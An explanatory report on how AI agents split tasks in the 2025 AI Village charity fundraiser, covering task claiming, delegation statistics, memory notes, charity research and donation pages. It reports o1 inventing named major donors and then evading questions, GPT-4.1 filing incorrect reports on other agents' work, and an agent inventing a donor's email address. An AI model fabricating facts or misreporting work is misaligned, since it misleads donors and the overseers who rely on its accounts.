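# How AI agents divided the work in the 2025 AI Village charity fundraiser

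## What was the AI Village fundraiser, and how was it run?

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals together on the live internet. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can look at a screen, click, type, run commands and send chat messages. The Village's first goal was a charity fundraiser, which ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025 and raised $1,984. Four agents at a time worked on it, built on Claude models from Anthropic, GPT and o-series models from OpenAI and, in the later weeks, a Gemini model from Google.

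Nobody assigned the agents roles. Each had its own computer, and they shared a goal and a group chat. Any division of labor had to come from discussion in the chat or from habit.

### The organizers and the goal

AI Digest, a project of the US nonprofit Sage, ran the experiment. AI Digest publishes explainers and demonstrations of what AI can do, and Sage also makes forecasting tools. *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, an AI Digest funding appeal last updated in June 2025, lists three team members: Adam Binksmith, the director; Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor who led the work on the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who wrote blog posts and handled outreach. The staff set the goal, replaced models and sometimes wrote in the chat. Viewers of the stream could also write there until AI Digest closed the chat to them later in 2025.

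The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who pitched it to Sage in August 2024. Tekofsky, in *Season 1 Recap*, describes the original proposal as 100 agents, each with its own computer and its own goal, with the whole process streamed. AI Digest built a smaller version, limited by money, in which four agents shared one goal and so had a common job to divide. Kokotajlo (2025), in *My pitch for the AI Village*, wrote that the project had only enough computing power to run four agents for two hours a day, and he donated $100,000 toward longer hours.

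AI Digest's timeline of the Village gives the goal as "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". When the AI Village newsletter introduced the project to the public a week in, it gave the goal as simply raising as much money for charity as possible. The staff summary that Kokotajlo quotes also omits "collaboratively". The word matters because teamwork on instruction is weaker evidence of how the agents behave than unprompted teamwork. Read strictly, though, it applies only to choosing the charity, and none of the versions specifies who should do what.

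The agents ran for about two hours a day. The newsletter announced daily sessions starting at 10am Pacific time, but *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's staff review from February 2026, says the early Village ran only on weekdays. The newsletter seems to be right for the first fortnight, since AI Digest's *GPT-4o* profile lists 12 days in the Village for that agent between 2 and 15 April, a period with only ten weekdays.

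The timeline lists 66 "agent hours" for the whole fundraiser. This must be the time for which the Village as a whole was running, not the sum of the four agents' hours, because three of the agents alone total 90. GPT-4o was active for 18 hours, and the profiles of the two other agents that left in April, AI Digest's *o1* and AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, list 30 and 42. The 66 hours are also close to the 60 hours of footage that Tekofsky reports. Four agents active throughout would have made 264 agent-hours, but the true figure is somewhat lower because GPT-4o kept pausing itself.

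### How an agent works

A model's scaffold is the software around it that supplies the prompt, tools, memory and screenshots. The fullest account of the Village's scaffold is Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, published in June 2026, more than a year after the fundraiser ended.

Each cycle begins with a prompt, which opens with text by the staff about the agent's situation, tools and current goal. The agent's earlier notes come next, followed by the latest events, which are new chat messages from the other agents and the agent's own recent actions, with its thoughts at the time. The model then chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as where on the screen to click, what text to type, or what message to send to the chat. A server carries out the instruction and takes a screenshot, which goes into the next prompt. The loop continues for as long as the Village is running.

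A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and hours of clicking would fill it. So every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down anything worth keeping from that stretch. The new note goes after the older ones, the events themselves drop out of the prompt, and the agent continues from its notes. Once the notes pass a certain length, the agent has to shorten them, with a minimum length so that it doesn't discard most of them.

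If an agent takes on a job but leaves it out of its notes, the job won't appear in its next prompt unless somebody mentions it again in the chat. Binksmith says that an agent will sometimes stop noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. By 2026 the agents also had a search tool that let them ask questions of another AI with access to the chat transcript from a given period, but an agent has to suspect that it has forgotten something before it will search.

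### What is on record for 2025

Only part of this setup is documented for April 2025. According to Tekofsky's review of 2025, each agent had a Linux computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account for mail, documents and file storage, and all the agents shared a group chat. The April 2025 newsletter mentions a pause function, which GPT-4o used on itself, once for 12 hours. The logs on the profile pages show that agents worked in computer sessions, each of which began with a stated purpose. On 15 April, for example, o1 started one titled "Fix GDrive sharing for GPT-4.1".

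Agents in the fundraiser kept notes and rewrote them, but it is unclear whether they did so every 40 actions. The last notes o1 wrote name GPT-4.1 as a teammate, so they date from 15 April or just after. They open with the remark that the text should replace the existing memory "in its entirety". Agents in 2025 may therefore have rewritten all their notes every time, whereas agents in 2026 mostly added to them. But o1 also remarks that it cut redundant wording, so this could equally be the occasional shortening that Binksmith describes.

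The 2025 scaffold certainly lacked other parts of the 2026 one. Agents now need the staff's permission before contacting strangers or posting on sites meant for people, and the tool for this was new in April 2026, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a page on the 2026 fundraiser. The 2025 agents could email a newspaper or post on Reddit without asking anyone. The scaffold's code is not public, but AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, an almost complete export of the Village's records, includes a dated log of changes to prompts, tools and memory. AI Digest tells researchers to read this log before comparing behavior across time.

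Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 to the project through the funding platform Manifund, wrote under the appeal that it was unclear how far to trust the scaffold to bring out what the models could do. Binksmith's answer relies on a comparison in which a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, run in a different scaffold, did about as well as the first, but that model did not exist in April 2025. Tekofsky concedes that the earlier models were weak at using a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and that agents able to send email through a direct software connection might still struggle with Gmail's buttons. A 2025 agent's failure at a task may therefore have had little to do with whether the task suited it.

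### Four separate computers

Each agent had its own computer. In Binksmith's description of the loop, an agent's prompt contains its own screenshots and actions but not those of the others, so each agent knew what the others were doing only from what they wrote in the chat. A picture saved on one machine was not available on the other three. The agents shared only the chat and whatever they put online, chiefly Google documents and spreadsheets, which the others could open only once the owner had set the permissions correctly. The agents did not realize until Day 35 that they were not all using one machine.

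This arrangement made it harder to split up a job. Agents couldn't look at each other's screens to see whether a task had been started or whether a report was accurate. An agent had to announce that it was starting, report that it had finished, and share the result through a working link.

### Who took part, and when

The fundraiser started with four agents. As newer models came out, AI Digest replaced all of them except Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

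| Agent at the start | Successor | Date of the change in 2025 | Day by the calendar | Day according to Tekofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | none | none | none |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | 15 April | 14 | 12 |
| o1 | o3 | 16 April | 15 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 April | 23 | 23 |

The dates come from AI Digest's timeline, which numbers every calendar day from 2 April, including weekends, so 15 April is Day 14. The day numbers in Tekofsky's recap disagree with these dates in two rows, those for GPT-4o and o1. The recap gives 12 and 13, which match the number of days each agent spent in the Village according to its profile. For these two, Tekofsky seems to have counted only the days on which the Village ran. The recap's number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows the calendar instead (its profile lists 19 days), so the recap mixes the two counts. Its day numbers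 are safe to use only with a date beside them.

Two smaller discrepancies concern the Village's start. Binksmith says it has been running since 1 April, but the dataset and the timeline both begin on 2 April. The header of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profile gives its joining date as 27 January 2025, two months before the Village was public. The January date is probably left over from testing.

### How far to trust the sources

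Almost everything known about the fundraiser comes from AI Digest or from the agents, and these records are of very unequal quality.

Screenshots and timestamped action logs are the best evidence of what an agent did. The dataset contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use and about 123,000 chat messages, but these cover the Village's whole history, and the fundraiser was a small, early part of it. AI Digest reviews each request for access to the dataset by hand. It has also withheld the exact prompts, which it may release separately to vetted researchers, so most outsiders cannot check whether the April 2025 instructions contained any hint about dividing the work.

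The chat transcript is an excellent record of what the agents wrote, but a much less reliable record of what they did. AI Digest advises users of the dataset to treat "an agent's narration as a claim, not ground truth", because agents, especially older models, sometimes misread their screens, misunderstand what happened or report it wrongly. The models in the fundraiser are among the oldest in the Village. When an agent announces that it has sent an email, the message is good evidence that it had taken on that task, but the screenshots are needed to check whether the email was sent.

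Tekofsky's recap is the most reliable source after the raw record. Tekofsky worked on the project and could check events against the footage, but was also telling an entertaining story while AI Digest was looking for donors. The staff used software to summarize 60 hours of footage on five channels (four computers and the chat), then drew their general observations from the high-level reports. The recap is therefore more reliable on single events, such as the suspension of an account, than on how well the agents worked together.

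An agent's memory shows what information the agent had to work with, but it is a poor source of facts. On 23 April, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes listed donations of $1,451 for one charity and $253.17 for the other, but gave the total as $1,678 instead of $1,704.17. They also listed three supporters for the second charity in one line and four in another. Such errors can last a long time. The agents in the 2026 fundraiser believed for weeks that their predecessors had raised $232, a figure they had taken from a single donation page, until Binksmith corrected them.

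The least reliable sources are the life stories on the profile pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, wrote most of those for the fundraiser's agents, and each carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. According to the notes on the dataset, the models that summarized days, agents and goals could not see inside the computer sessions, so they had to rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did. Some of the mistakes are obvious. The header of GPT-4o's profile lists its departure as 15 April 2025, but the story below has it working "through Day 190", which would be 8 October. The story of o1 has it retired by Day 10, but it left on Day 15.

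The figures at the top of each profile look more reliable than the prose, but only some of them measure the fundraiser. GPT-4o (237 chat messages, 143 computer sessions) and o1 (355 and 141) had left the Village before the end of April, as had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (564 and 207), if one ignores the odd January date. The totals for the other four agents include activity after the fundraiser ended. Those in AI Digest's *o3* profile run to November 2025, and those in AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* profile run to February 2026. In AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* profile, a newer text by Claude Sonnet 5.5 has also replaced the earlier account. It follows the agent up to November 2026 and includes almost nothing about the two weeks it spent raising money.

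## How was it settled which agent did which task?

An agent usually got a task by starting it, and kept it by continuing to work on it. It announced in the chat what it would do, opened a computer session, and often returned to the same job the next day. Agents seldom asked one another for anything. Staff and viewers could assign work or take it away. AI Digest replaced a model three times, and each new model had to find its own work.

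### How agents came by their tasks

The earliest recorded claim to a task came on 2 April, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, within minutes of receiving the goal, that it would "create a document to compile information about potential charities", according to its AI Digest profile. An announcement like this let the other agents know that someone was doing a task, but it didn't stop them from working on it too. Tekofsky reports that the two Claude models tried to set up a JustGiving donation page in parallel, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. By May, o3 had a firmer way to claim tasks. On Day 34 (5 May), GPT-4.1 stopped reviewing some Gmail drafts that o3 had marked as "LOCKED", because o3 "currently retains exclusive control", according to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* profile.

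Agents tended to continue with tasks they had started. On 14 April, o1 had a session titled "Send press release email attachment", according to the session log in its AI Digest profile. The next day it checked whether an email to a press address had bounced, then opened another session to "Find/contact more local media outlets". Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a Twitter account in the first week and was still the one tweeting at the end.

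Having separate computers probably strengthened this habit. An agent that opened an account was logged in to it on its own machine, and any other agent would have needed the password and a way past the site's security checks. When o1 tried to log in to a Twitter account, a "Suspicious login prevented" screen stopped it. Agents also tried to agree on who would do some jobs in advance, mainly by splitting the social media platforms among themselves.

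Requests from one agent to another are the least documented way that tasks were assigned. The title of o1's file-sharing session on 15 April shows that the work was for GPT-4.1, which had joined that day. GPT-4.1 may have asked for it, or o1 may have volunteered after reading a complaint in the chat. AI Digest's written accounts of the fundraiser quote no dated message of one agent assigning another a task. The closest is an undated message from o1, which was waiting for the two Claudes to finish researching Zeffy, a donation platform, so that it could combine their findings. Some arrangement must have preceded that message, but it is unclear who proposed it.

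Staff instructions are easier to find, and the clearest ones took work away from agents. GPT-4o's AI Digest profile says that Zak Miller told it to stop using its computer on 2 April, and that it complied at once. The staff later prompted GPT-4.1 to go to sleep because it was filling the chat with distracting messages, according to a later AI Village post. Other instructions changed how the agents worked but did not settle who did what. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the second goal ended, Binksmith recalls telling the agents to type in the chat instead of sharing Google Docs. They responded by banning Google Docs and writing LibreOffice files on their own machines, where no other agent could open them.

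Viewers could also give an agent a task. The AI Village newsletter reported that in the first week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took up a viewer's suggestion and used ChatGPT to make a Studio Ghibli-style profile picture of the four agents. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that nothing in the chat distinguished staff from viewers, and that the agents had learned from experience which people could fix things.

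Inheriting a task from a replaced agent is the route with the least evidence behind it. o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and both concentrated on a single task, but Tekofsky describes o1's task as Reddit and o3's as making images. Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April and, according to Tekofsky (2026) in *More capable AI, less money raised*, devoted itself to search and file sharing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had spent its last day checking donations. The closest match is between GPT-4o, which confirmed donation totals, and GPT-4.1, which copied donor comments and updated spreadsheets. But both descriptions come from the machine-written life stories, and the similarity doesn't show that one agent handed its work over to the other.

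Claude 3.5 Sonnet made something like a handover on 23 April, the day before it left. It opened one session to share the addresses of the JustGiving pages and another to verify them, then made three more checks of the donations, each labeled "final" and "before transition", all within 22 minutes. No dated record shows which agent, if any, took over the checking. Its successor probably did not receive its notes. Tekofsky writes that a retired agent can return to the Village with its memory intact, which suggests that the notes stay with the model that wrote them. If so, the successor would have had to learn about unfinished work from the chat or from shared documents.

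### How often agents directed one another

AI Digest counts "delegations", cases in which one agent directs another, and gives each model a rate per hour. A positive rate means that the model directed others more than they directed it. AI Digest doesn't publish a formula, but its counts fit requests made minus requests received, divided by hours. Over its whole stay, o3 made 192 requests and received 51 in 520 hours, which works out to +0.27 per hour, and its profile gives +0.3. GPT-4.1 made 6 requests and received 24 in 64 hours, which works out to −0.28, and its published rate is −0.3.

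The profiles of o1 and GPT-4o give the figures for the fundraiser. In both, o3 has a rate of +0.4, GPT-4.1 has −0.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have −0.1, and the other three models have zero. AI Digest does not state what period these figures cover, but they appear to cover the fundraiser, the only goal that o1 and GPT-4o worked on. Both profiles list only the seven models that took part in it. They include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which arrived after o1 and GPT-4o had left, but not the two models that joined on 22 and 23 May. They also give GPT-4.1 a lower rate of chat messages than it had over its whole stay, so the period must have ended before GPT-4.1 left on 22 May.

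These rates represent very few requests. o1 was active for 30 of the fundraiser's 66 hours, which left about 36 for o3. At +0.4 per hour, o3 made roughly 14 more requests than it received in just over three weeks, or less than one a day. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 received between six and ten more than it made. A rate of zero means only that an agent made as many requests as it received, but AI Digest gives the counts for two of these agents. It lists one request made and one received for o1, and none made or received for GPT-4o.

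Those two agents opened 284 computer sessions between them. One job could take many sessions, but a single recorded request from another agent can still account for only a small part of the work. Nearly all of it must have come from the agents' own initiative, general discussion in the chat, or people. In its life story, GPT-4o accepts "assignments" without complaint, but if the count of requests is right, none of them came from another agent.

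The count may well miss some cases, because a suggestion to the whole group might not be counted as one agent directing another. o1's wait for the two Claudes might have come from such a suggestion. The agents did at least compare each other's abilities. Before GPT-4o left, o1 wrote a team assessment that credited GPT-4o with "deep reasoning" and faulted it for tending to "hang" during long tasks. We don't know whether anyone used the assessment to divide the work.

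o3 was already the most directive agent in the early figures, and it became much more so after the fundraiser. Its rate is +0.8 in GPT-4.1's profile, whose figures also cover part of the second goal. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that o3 at some point gave itself the title "ops lead" and was keen to instruct the others from then on.

### Agreeing to a task and doing it

For the agents that gave or received more requests, AI Digest also reports how often the other party agreed and how often it followed through. None of these figures covers the fundraiser alone.

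| Agent and period | Direction | Requests | Agreed | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 15 April to 22 May 2025 | received | 24 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, same period | made | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| o3, 16 April to 30 November 2025 | received | 51 | 100% | 82% |
| o3, same period | made | 192 | 96% | 71% |

GPT-4.1's figures are more useful here than o3's. The fundraiser took up well over half of GPT-4.1's time in the Village but only about 7% of o3's, so o3's percentages mostly describe later goals with other teammates. GPT-4.1 agreed to 23 of 24 requests and carried out 18. Tekofsky reports that during the fundraiser it took on and then dropped, among other tasks, creating a Twitter account.

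Agents almost always agreed in both cases, so agreement was a poor guide to whether the work would get done. When an agent accepted a task from another, the chance that it would be finished was perhaps three in four. The perfect score for GPT-4.1's own requests is based on only six cases, so it is weak evidence of skill at asking.

### Why more talk did not mean more coordination

AI Digest calls the number of chat messages per hour "a rough proxy" for how social a model is, as opposed to working alone. In the table below, the rates for requests and messages probably cover only the fundraiser. The rates for computer actions, such as clicks, keystrokes and commands, cover each agent's whole time in the Village, or its time so far if it was still there.

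| Agent | Requests made minus received, per hour | Chat messages per hour | Computer actions per hour | Period for computer actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.1 | 40.4 | 176 | April 2025 to November 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.2 | 37.8 | 55 | April to May 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.1 | 13.9 | 120 | April 2025 to February 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 12.8 | 109 | April 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 12.5 | 149 | until April 2025 |
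| o1 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 75 | April 2025 |
| o3 | +0.4 | 10.0 | 130 | April to November 2025 |

In this group, how much an agent wrote is a poor proxy for how much it directed others. The agent that wrote the least, o3, did the most directing, while GPT-4.1 wrote almost four times as much but mainly received requests. Over their whole stays, o3 made one request for every 38 messages it posted, and GPT-4.1 made one for about every 490.

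Most of the difference seems to come from repetition. According to its life story, GPT-4.1 posted nearly the same message more than 40 times in half an hour on 5 May, saying that o3 held the Gmail drafts and that GPT-4.1 was pausing its own work. One message would have been enough to coordinate, and the repeats gave the other agents nothing new while taking up room in their prompts. Over its whole time in the village, GPT-4.1 wrote nearly one message for every computer action, while the other six agents took between six and eleven actions per message.

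Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate may have a similar cause. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the model sometimes narrated its clicks in the chat, against instructions in its prompt. Once, while stuck in a computer session, it kept posting that this was definitely its last turn but didn't call the function to end the session. Binksmith doesn't date either behavior, so both may have happened during the second goal.

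Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the strongest evidence that an agent can work well in a team without talking much. It "ran most of the fundraiser", according to AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers*, while sending about a third as many messages per hour as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1. It also rarely gave orders, making 24 requests in ten months, or about one for every 510 messages.

The number of computer actions is no better a measure of useful work. GPT-4o took 109 actions an hour, but some of those opened a drawing program when it was looking for its email.

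### How memory carried a job to the next day

In 2025 the agents had to rely on their notes and the chat even to remember the goal from one day to the next. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the staff had sent the goal once, at the start, and that the standing prompt did not repeat it.

According to the same interview, an agent could add a line to its notes after each chat message or computer session, and it compressed them only when they grew too long. o1's full rewrite in mid-April was therefore probably one of these compressions. The notes the agent kept at that point determined which work it continued.

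In its last notes, from about 14 April, GPT-4o turned a passing suggestion from Miller, to close unused browser tabs and programs, into a role. It described this as part of the team's approach and wrote that it had been "actively managing the browser environment" to keep things running smoothly. Anyone who started the day with those notes would think closing tabs was a standing duty. This did little for the team, because GPT-4o could only tidy its own machine.

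Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes led it to keep checking donations, though they did not begin by assigning that task to anyone. The notes of 23 April open with donation totals for the two charities, the number of supporters and a list headed "verified donations", with names and amounts. For an agent whose notes consisted largely of donation figures, the obvious next step was to see whether the figures had changed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent its final sessions doing so.

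The opening of o1's last notes is much less help in working out who did which task. o1 names the four teammates, gives the targets and the $400 raised so far, and records that "we" have held a question-and-answer session on Twitter and distributed a press release. It uses "we" throughout and doesn't mention who did either, although it had spent several days trying to email that press release.

Summarizing makes such losses likely. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village in 2026, Kozobarich describes how a conclusion can survive repeated summaries while the reasoning and doubts behind it disappear. In the same way, the note that GPT-4o closes tabs could remain after the reason Miller suggested it is lost, and GPT-4o would then have no way to tell when to stop.

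As Tekofsky points out, the effects of the notes can't be separated from the models' own tendencies, because the Village had only one copy of each model, with one memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have kept checking donations because its notes were full of them, or it may have filled its notes with donations because it was inclined to check them. Giving the same notes to a different model would help distinguish between these explanations.

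By the next goal, at least one agent was writing down roles. GPT-4.1's notes of 21 May 2025 include a section on who does what, which lists GPT-4.1 as in charge of audits and logs and o3 as in charge of the venue and logistics for a live event.

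## Who researched the charities and wrote the documents?

All four original agents researched charities and wrote documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the most, and o1 made the comparison spreadsheet that the staff mentioned in their launch post. The research led to a defensible choice of charity within a day. The planning documents that followed are harder to justify, because there is little sign that anyone used most of them.

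### Choosing Helen Keller International

The agents picked Helen Keller International on the first day, according to Tekofsky. Among other programs, the charity supports campaigns that give vitamin A supplements to young children in sub-Saharan Africa. Binksmith wrote in the AI Village newsletter's launch post that the agents chose it "after much deliberation", but the Village ran for only about two hours a day, so they can't have deliberated for long.

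Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened a document to collect candidate charities. According to its AI Digest profile, it also looked up Helen Keller International's cost-effectiveness and made its own comparison spreadsheets. o1 worked through the top charities of GiveWell, a US nonprofit that looks for the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet collected impact figures for several charities GiveWell recommends. GPT-4o preferred the World Wildlife Fund, writing that it was "intrigued by their commitment to environmental conservation".

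Neither Binksmith nor Tekofsky explains why the agents chose Helen Keller International. My best guess is that they chose it because it had the lowest figure for the cost of saving a life among GiveWell's four top charities. o1 quoted that figure, and both Claudes had looked at similar ones. This would also explain why the World Wildlife Fund, which isn't one of GiveWell's top charities, dropped out. But the fund may have dropped out because GPT-4o hardly argued for it. According to its AI Digest profile, GPT-4o spent much of the day sharing a document with its teammates, one email address at a time, while they moved on to the decision.

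The agents' goal was to raise as much money as possible, not to find the most effective charity. An agent that cared only about the total might have looked for a charity that donors already favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did look at a list of such charities at some point. In a message in its AI Digest profile, it reports that Forbes listed Feeding America, Good360 and St. Jude as the top three recipients of private donations. The group chose none of them, so the agents seem to have based their choice on where money would do the most good.

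At least three of the four agents did much the same research. There may also have been two sets of comparison spreadsheets, though the second appears only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's machine-written life story. The agents apparently all relied on GiveWell rather than different sources, so their agreement added little to what one of them could have found alone. The overlap also took little extra time, because they had finished by the end of the day.

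The agents did divide some of the later research. The two Claudes were to look into Zeffy for o1 and find out how best to word an appeal for donations. According to o1's life story, o1 never finished the job.

### What the $3,500 figure means

o1 wrote that Helen Keller International's vitamin A program "saves a life for about $3,500", according to its AI Digest profile. The profile describes o1 as calculating cost-effectiveness, but the number matches GiveWell's exactly, so o1 probably copied it. GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in January 2025, gives the following averages for the grants it directed to its top charities in 2021–2023.

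| Charity | Program | Cost per life saved | Cost of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $2 per child |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria medicine | $4,500 | $7 per child |
| New Incentives | Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | $148 per additional infant vaccinated |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Mosquito nets | $5,500 | $5 per net |

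Saving a life costs far more than supplying a dose because most of the children would have survived anyway. Dividing the first row's two rounded figures gives roughly 1,750 children supplied for each life saved. GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life by combining the cost of reaching a child with the expected fall in child mortality, then adjusting for the chance that somebody else would have paid. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl’s Vitamin A Supplementation Program* (2024) puts the fall in mortality at about 4% to 12% and the chance of replacement funding at about 20% to 45%, depending on the country. The resulting cost of saving a life ranges from about $1,000 to $8,500. The $3,500 is a weighted average across grants that varied widely in value.

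o1 therefore had the right number, but GiveWell advises against using it to rank charities. It does not consider the charity with the lowest average a better place to give than its other recommendations, because that charity may have no room for more money at the same price. GiveWell rounds the averages up to the next $500, since its models can't reliably separate programs that differ by a few hundred dollars. It also leaves out donations that people make to a charity without directing them to a specific funding opportunity, and the gifts to the agents' donation page were probably of this kind. GiveWell's average was a reasonable way to give donors a sense of scale. It was not the price of saving a life with the next donation.

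The agents used the figure less accurately after they added Malaria Consortium as a second charity. On 23 April, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in its notes that the cost was "~$3,500 per life saved each". GiveWell's average for Malaria Consortium was $4,500 at the time, and *Our Top Charities*, which GiveWell updated in September 2025, listed it as $4,000. The error may have come from the agents' fundraising targets, which were $3,500 for each charity. The first target was probably meant to pay for saving one life. By GiveWell's averages, the $1,984 they raised would cover slightly more than half the cost of saving one life.

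By the last day, the campaign was applying the figure to the wrong charity. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, its closing appeal of 9 May on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Malaria Consortium could save a life for approximately $3,500 and gave no such figure for Helen Keller International. GiveWell had estimated about $3,500 for one grant to Malaria Consortium, in the Nigerian state of Borno, but $6,500 for another in Togo. Nothing in the appeal suggests that its writer meant the Borno grant.

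The same appeal contains an arithmetic error. It listed vitamin A supplements at about $1 per child per year, but included the claim that $100 could protect about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency. At $1 each, $100 would cover 100 children, and at GiveWell's price of $2 it would cover 50. The 67 comes from dividing $100 by $1.50, the appeal's price for a cycle of malaria medicine. The appeal also included the claim that the supplements cut child mortality by "up to 24%", twice the top of GiveWell's range. The forum is for people interested in effective giving, many of whom would know GiveWell's estimates, so it was a poor place for such mistakes. Several agents had researched these charities, but apparently none of them checked the final text against GiveWell's pages.

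### The documents and their use

According to its profile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about 73 Google Docs. This count is best read as "dozens" because it comes from the machine-written part of the profile. That part also credits the agent with raising $400, although the campaign total was about $1,700 by the time the agent left.

| Document | Writer | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Charity comparison spreadsheet | o1 | Probably informed the choice of charity |
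| Strategic action plans and goal reviews | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| Social media content schedules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None; most of the social media work lapsed |
| Question-and-answer sheet for Twitter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least in part | Likely, since the event took place |
| Presentation for the same event | GPT-4o | Shared with the team for review |
| Donor incentives | GPT-4o | Included in a forum post, according to its notes |
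| Reports on other agents' work | GPT-4.1 | None; some were wrong |
| Closing appeal | Probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Published on 9 May |

The documents most likely to have been useful were those for the question-and-answer session on Twitter, because they were written for a specific event that the agents did hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed and updated the sheet of questions and answers. GPT-4o's notes describe a finished presentation on the agents' mission, vitamin A deficiency and malaria prevention. On 14 April, GPT-4o opened a computer session to prepare for the event, then four more over the next 35 minutes to monitor the questions and respond. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hosting. It is unclear whether anyone copied an answer from the sheet.

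The content schedules were less likely to be useful. Tekofsky writes that basically no agent except Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept up a working social media campaign, so any schedule for the other agents' accounts went unfollowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also spent time on planning. According to its life story, when somebody asked it to update Twitter, it spent three computer sessions documenting its plans before it posted anything.

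GPT-4o's donor incentives were a better idea than most of the plans, but the agents were poorly placed to deliver them. GPT-4o proposed social media shout-outs when the campaign reached $500, personalized emails at $1,000 and virtual meet-and-greets at $2,500. According to its notes, the offer was in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That post can't be the closing appeal, which doesn't mention rewards and appeared more than three weeks after GPT-4o had left.

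The campaign had raised only about $400 when GPT-4o left on 15 April, so the first two rewards it had offered came due after it was gone, and the third never came due. There is no sign that another agent took them over. Personalized emails would also have required donors' addresses, which the agents seem not to have had. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors, it drafted the whole message and then invented an address, and a person had to point out that the address wasn't real. Tekofsky doesn't connect this attempt with GPT-4o's offer, but both depended on the same missing contact details.

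GPT-4.1 produced the weakest documents. According to Tekofsky, it wrote many Google Docs that nobody used, as well as incorrect reports about what the other agents had done. The incorrect reports could do more damage than the unused documents, since teammates on other machines couldn't easily check the reports.

### Did writing get in the way of fundraising?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the agents' life stories, judged research and documentation to be among their strengths. It called systematic documentation Claude 3.5 Sonnet's greatest strength and praised o1's early research on GiveWell. This judgment is right relative to the agents' other work, since they could usually finish a document but might be stuck for days on a web form or an email with an attachment.

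Not all of the finished work was accurate, however. The published closing appeal gave the wrong cost per life. When Binksmith pressed o1 about major donors, it made up "three key philanthropic individuals" and a family foundation that had supported Helen Keller International. As skepticism grew, o1 replied that it was not at liberty to confirm or deny any identities. The choice of charity holds up much better, largely because GiveWell had already done the difficult part of the research.

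Tekofsky reports that the agents often spent much of their time on Google Docs, progress trackers and "insight reports", until the staff had to urge them to "do something else instead". Tekofsky does not date this request or name the agents it was meant for. AI Digest's timeline contains the same criticism, that the agents wrote coordination documents "instead of actually fundraising", but a model wrote that summary and may have taken the point from the staff's remarks in the chat.

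Nobody has published a measurement of how much time the agents spent writing. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did create 73 documents, it created about one for every three of its computer sessions, and it spent other sessions revising or sharing them. The profiles of o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet list each agent's last five sessions, which date from later in April. Only one of those 15 titles, GPT-4o's preparation for the Twitter event, suggests writing a document. The others concern email, media contacts, file sharing, questions on Twitter and donation checks. The staff's request may have worked by then, or the agents may have written most of their plans in the first two weeks, but 15 sessions are too few to tell.

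Stopping the agents from writing documents did not make them good fundraisers. Tekofsky adds that when they turned to other things, viewers' requests still easily distracted them, or they didn't know what would bring in money. Planning documents may have filled time that the agents had no better use for.

The hours spent writing plans may also have reduced donations only slightly. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 fundraisers, Tekofsky says that most donations in 2025 came from people watching the agents. Two donor messages in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!", fit this account because they congratulate the fundraisers and don't mention malaria. Donors like these were already watching, and they gave despite the time spent on plans. The writing may instead have taken time from outreach to people who had never heard of the campaign.

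## Who set up the donation pages and kept track of the money?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the campaign's main donation page and probably the second one too. Donors paid through JustGiving, a website where people collect money for registered charities, so the agents never held the money themselves. At least four agents kept count of the donations, although the two pages had only 26 supporters between them by the last day.

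### Opening the Helen Keller page

Tekofsky dates the donation page to the first day, 2 April, when the agents also chose Helen Keller International. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both set out to make it. Each had to register an account before it could write an appeal, set a target and publish the page.

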